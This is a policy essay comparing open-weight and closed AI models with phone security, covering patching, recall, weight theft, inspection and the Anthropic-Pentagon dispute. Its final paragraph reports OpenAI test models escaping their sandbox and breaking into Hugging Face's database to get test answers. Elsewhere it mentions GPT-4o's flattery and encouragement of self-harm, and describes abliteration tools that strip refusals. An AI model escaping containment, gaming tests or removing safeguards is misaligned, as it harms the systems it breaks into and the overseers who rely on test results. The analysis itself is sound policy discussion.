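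| Closed AI model | The developer, who sees the requests, and outsiders who can only ask it questions | The developer | Hours or days for a filter or a return to an older version, longer for retraining | Nobody outside the company, unless someone has stolen the weights |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Anyone who studies the weights, though nobody sees all the requests | The publisher, in a new version, and each user on their own copy | As long as each user likes | Anyone who wants it |

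With both the iPhone and the closed model, one company can write the fix and offer it to everybody. iPhone users still have to install it, and Google Threat Intelligence Group found Coruna in use almost two years after Apple's fix. Users of a closed model have nothing to install. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how quickly a closed model can change. Outside evaluators found that an April 2025 update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm, so OpenAI went back to the previous version for everyone. OpenAI can't do this with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people download from the hosting site Hugging Face over 3 million times a month.

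Developers of closed models can act fast, but their fixes are often less complete than Apple's. A correct repair to a memory error normally ends attacks through that error, whereas blocking one wording of a malicious prompt leaves other wordings that may still work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review guided by more than 100 experts, concluded that developers had made their safeguards harder to get around but that attackers still succeeded at a high rate.

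The comparison with Android works well when a business has built a product on an open-weight model. The product inherits the model's flaws. After the publisher releases a repaired version, the business has to redo its own changes and test the result, as Samsung does with Google's patches, and the publisher can't force it to update. A small firm could plausibly take as long as the slowest phone makers. Casper and colleagues add that an open-weight model often passes through many parties, any of which could introduce harmful behaviour, much as someone added Triada to the firmware of cheap phones. However, the business holds the weights and can pay somebody to retrain them, while the owner of an abandoned phone usually has no comparable option.

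### Who wants the fix

Phone owners want security fixes because they lose money or privacy when their phones are hacked. Someone who misuses an AI model harms other people and gets what they asked for, so they have no reason to install a safer version.

Some users remove the safeguards from AI models. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) describes "abliteration", which changes a model's weights so that it can no longer refuse requests. Hugging Face lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. A tool called Heretic automates the process, which can take a few minutes and two lines of instructions. These counts don't measure how many people use the models or why, and many users may simply be tired of refusals to harmless questions, but they do show that demand for models without safeguards is large and growing.

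Update rates mean different things for phones and for open-weight models. If a million phones have a flaw and 90% of their owners install the fix, attackers have 90% fewer phones to attack. But suppose a million people use a flawed open-weight model, and 1,000 of them are criminals. If 90% of the users switch to a safer version but all the criminals keep the old one, misuse does not fall.

A model that helps criminals is more like a hacking tool, such as Coruna or DarkSword, than like an iPhone. The thieves who used DarkSword had no reason to replace it with a harmless version, and criminals have no reason to replace a model that helps them with a safer one. This is a strong point in favour of closed models, which developers can change without the user's agreement, and the phone comparison obscures it by treating the user as the potential victim. The point doesn't apply when the flaw hurts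 the user, for example when a model gives bad medical advice, because most people would want that repaired.

Supporters of open weights can reply that the victims still want protection. If a model helps criminals attack Firefox users, Mozilla can repair Firefox, and most users will install the update. Apple stopped DarkSword in the same way, without taking the kit away from anyone. This reply is good for hacking, at least where people get updates, but much weaker for biology, because a vaccine against a new virus would take far longer than a software update.

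### Recalling a release

Google can disable or remove a harmful app on a phone that has Play Protect, and Apple can stop one from launching. A developer has no such control over model weights that other people have downloaded. Microsoft released its WizardLM 2 model in April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later, after realising that it had skipped a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and reposted it on GitHub and Hugging Face.

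Hosting sites can still remove a model that turns out to be dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* considers this a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, but not to determined ones, who can find copies elsewhere or may have saved their own.

The ability to recall a release clearly favours closed models, but the record of phones suggests that recall has limits. XCPE switched off Play Protect on infected devices, and the makers of UltraMob told victims to switch it off themselves. Once DarkSword's code had appeared on GitHub, it was as impossible to recall as published model weights.

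Publishers who can't recall a model have to take more precautions before releasing it. Casper and colleagues suggest staged release, in which the developer first offers limited access and watches for unexpected uses while it can still change its plans. Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data, which leaves less for a criminal to bring back by retraining. According to research cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this is ten times more effective at preventing harmful retraining than defences added after training.

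Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of dangerous biology, and that one method used less than 1% of the computing needed for training. But a version tried on gpt-oss did not work, and it is unclear whether filtering can remove a model's ability to attack computer systems without also removing its ability to defend them, since both use much the same knowledge. Filtering therefore looks most promising for biology and least promising for hacking. Updating victims' software helps against hacking but not against biological threats, so an open-weight publisher could reasonably rely on both filtering and updates. However, neither has been seriously tested against a model as capable as those of late 2026.

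### Which Android is the right match

Android with Google's services is only partly open. Google keeps some control through its app scanner, direct updates and new developer checks, though Pogorelec notes that these checks apply only to certified devices. Nobody has comparable control over a model running on someone else's computer.

Downloaded weights are more like uncertified Android than certified Android. Anyone can change the public Android code and install it on a device that Google doesn't control through a licence agreement. An open-weight model that people use through a cloud company is more like certified Android, because the company can watch for misuse and close accounts.

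Most of the evidence about Android concerns phones with some central control. Google's Android infection rates exclude devices without Play Protect, so the best statistics leave out the phones most like downloaded model weights. Someone who cites Android's low infection rates to show that open-weight models are safe is relying partly on protections that those models don't have.

The point weakens the case for open weights, but it doesn't show that uncertified Android is less safe. GrapheneOS, which is uncertified, gave some of its users the SQLite fix eight months before Google's public bulletin, while XCPE came from a Google-certified manufacturer. An average for uncertified phones would combine one of the most security-minded projects with some of the most careless manufacturers, so even a reliable average would help little in judging open-weight models as a group.

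### Stolen tools and stolen weights

Coruna seems to have been a secret tool that leaked from its developers. If the weights of a closed model can leak too, the model may not stay closed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says there had been no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. This is only moderately reassuring, because a company might not notice a theft or might not announce one.

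Researchers rate how well a company protects its model weights on a five-level scale from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) summarises the levels. A system at level 1 can probably stop amateurs, and one at level 2 can probably stop most professional attackers who make a moderate effort. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and level 4 should stop most standard operations by the most capable institutions. A company at level 5 could plausibly claim to stop most of those institutions' top-priority operations.

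Laboratories do not publish their levels, so the available figures are outsiders' estimates. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, guessed that most leading laboratories were moving from level 2 to level 3. The newsletter *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts them at roughly level 3. If they are at level 3, they should be able to stop someone like Peter Williams, the manager who stole from Trenchant, but perhaps not a determined government.

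Level 5 is a long way off. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, calls securing weights against the best attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a level 5 standard for AI data centres, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that securing buildings and the hardware supply would take years.

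One of the more practical ideas is to slow a thief down. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* proposes a scheme to increase the time that a secret theft takes from minutes or hours to days or years. Suppose that a model's weights fill one terabyte. A thief who can copy 100 megabytes a second needs

1,000,000 MB / 100 MB per second = 10,000 seconds

which is less than three hours. If the only route that nobody would notice carries one gigabyte a day, the theft takes 1,000 days, and the model will be obsolete before it is complete.

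An exploit kit such as Coruna loses much of its value when Apple fixes the flaws it uses, but no update from the developer can disable stolen model weights. They lose value only as better models appear and defences improve. Coruna's users also had to send it to their victims, which is how Google captured it, whereas a thief can run a stolen model privately for years. However, the largest models need expensive computers, so an ordinary criminal would gain little from the weights unless somebody else hosted the model.

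Know-how can also leak. Google Threat Intelligence Group warns that several groups now have Coruna's advanced techniques and can reuse them with new vulnerabilities. RAND similarly says that AI laboratories' insights into how to train models are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across many people and places.

Coruna is a better reason to guard model weights carefully than to publish them. The risk of theft modestly supports open weights, because secrecy protects less if it may not last. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects stolen weights to pose risks similar to those of open-weight models, potentially without any of the mitigations. If theft would be dangerous because criminals could remove the safeguards, publishing the same weights would be dangerous for the same reason, and criminals would get them sooner.

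### What outsiders can inspect

Bill Marczak's complaint about iPhones applies fairly well to closed models. Outsiders can question a closed model and study its answers, but they can't examine its internals to see why it gives them. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that publishing weights makes it more likely, though not certain, that somebody will find harmful flaws.

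In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test, and Hugging Face tried to reverse-engineer the attack with advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, their safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open-weight models instead. Apple made a comparable mistake when it removed an app that could have revealed spyware.

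Being able to inspect a system is one of the better arguments for openness, but it is less valuable for models than for phones. An investigator with full access to an iPhone can look through a list of programs for an unfamiliar one. A model's weights are billions of numbers, and researchers can only partly work out what they do.

Closed developers can reply that they are the only ones who can see how people use a model. In September 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News reports that the company banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. The publisher of an open-weight model would probably have known nothing about such use. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) suggests some indirect signs that a publisher could watch, such as misuse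 of similar closed models, altered versions on public sites and warnings from other companies, but it says these would not make up for being unable to see how people use the model. Although publishing weights helps outsiders find flaws in a model, it makes the people misusing it harder for anyone to find.

### Systems that fail together

Coruna could attack so many iPhones because they were so alike. Customers of a closed model also use much the same system, so a trick that works for one is likely to work for the rest until the developer blocks it. The signatories of the July letter had this risk in mind when they warned about single points of failure.

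Variety probably protects open-weight models less than it protects Android phones. An attacker may need another exploit for each type of chip in Android phones, whereas many of the thousands of modified open-weight models descend from the same few originals and inherit their weaknesses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to study an open-weight model to find flaws in similar closed ones.

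The uniformity of a closed model also helps its developer fix problems quickly, as OpenAI did when it returned to an older version of GPT-4o. A flaw in an open-weight model may affect many products that never receive the fix. Closed models therefore have a slight advantage on security flaws, provided that the developer notices the problem and acts. Open models have the advantage when the danger is losing access, because a company with its own copy can keep working while others wait for the service to return.

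### When the controller is the risk

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is the clearest example of a customer treating a developer's control as a danger. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The government responded in early 2026 by designating the company a supply chain risk under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to stop its contractors from using Claude on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts and got opposite results.

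In August a federal judge in California found that the first designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and described the government's evidence as "slim" (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

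The appeals case was about a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing that covers the risk that someone may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Anthropic argued that this language was meant for hostile actors. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean to arrange, operate or control skilfully, which requires no bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that the company "might manipulate Claude's design" to block work the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

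The evidence for this fear was fairly weak. At a hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer said that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the version for government users, once it was delivered. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court instead relied on two points: Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates, and Claude had refused tasks in the past. Anthropic had since resolved those cases.

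Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to address "nefarious actors" and deception. She pointed out that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce contract limits that the Pentagon finds unreasonable. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies that supported Anthropic in court, shares her concern. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, sides with the Pentagon, arguing that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for military operations when it reserves control over lawful uses.

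Neither ruling may be final. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The September ruling found only that the Pentagon could reasonably fear interference, in an area where judges defer to the government, not that Anthropic had interfered.

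Apple's record contains a similar problem. When the Chinese government wanted VPN apps removed, it only had to persuade Apple, because iPhone owners in China had no other app store. The American government also put pressure on a single company, Anthropic, though to remove limits rather than impose them. Someone who already has a model's weights depends much less on how such a dispute ends.

This is a strong argument for open weights if the customer can run its own model and needs to be sure of it, as an army or a government does. Holding the weights would not remove whatever the publisher had trained into the model, which was part of the court's worry about Claude, but it would let the customer test and retrain the model. The argument is much weaker when applied to public safety. People who fear mass surveillance see the limits that the Pentagon objected to as safeguards, and criminals also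 use the ability to remove such limits. A customer that dislikes a supplier's limits can also buy from another supplier, as Anthropic's lawyer told the court.

The controller may also hold versions of a model that are more dangerous than anything it sells. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* describes a break-in at Hugging Face by models that OpenAI was testing internally for hacking ability. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, and OpenAI had made all of them less likely to refuse requests. They used a previously unknown flaw to get out of the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production database to find the answers to the test. OpenAI alone decided its response, which was to promise strict controls on such tests and give Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted users.
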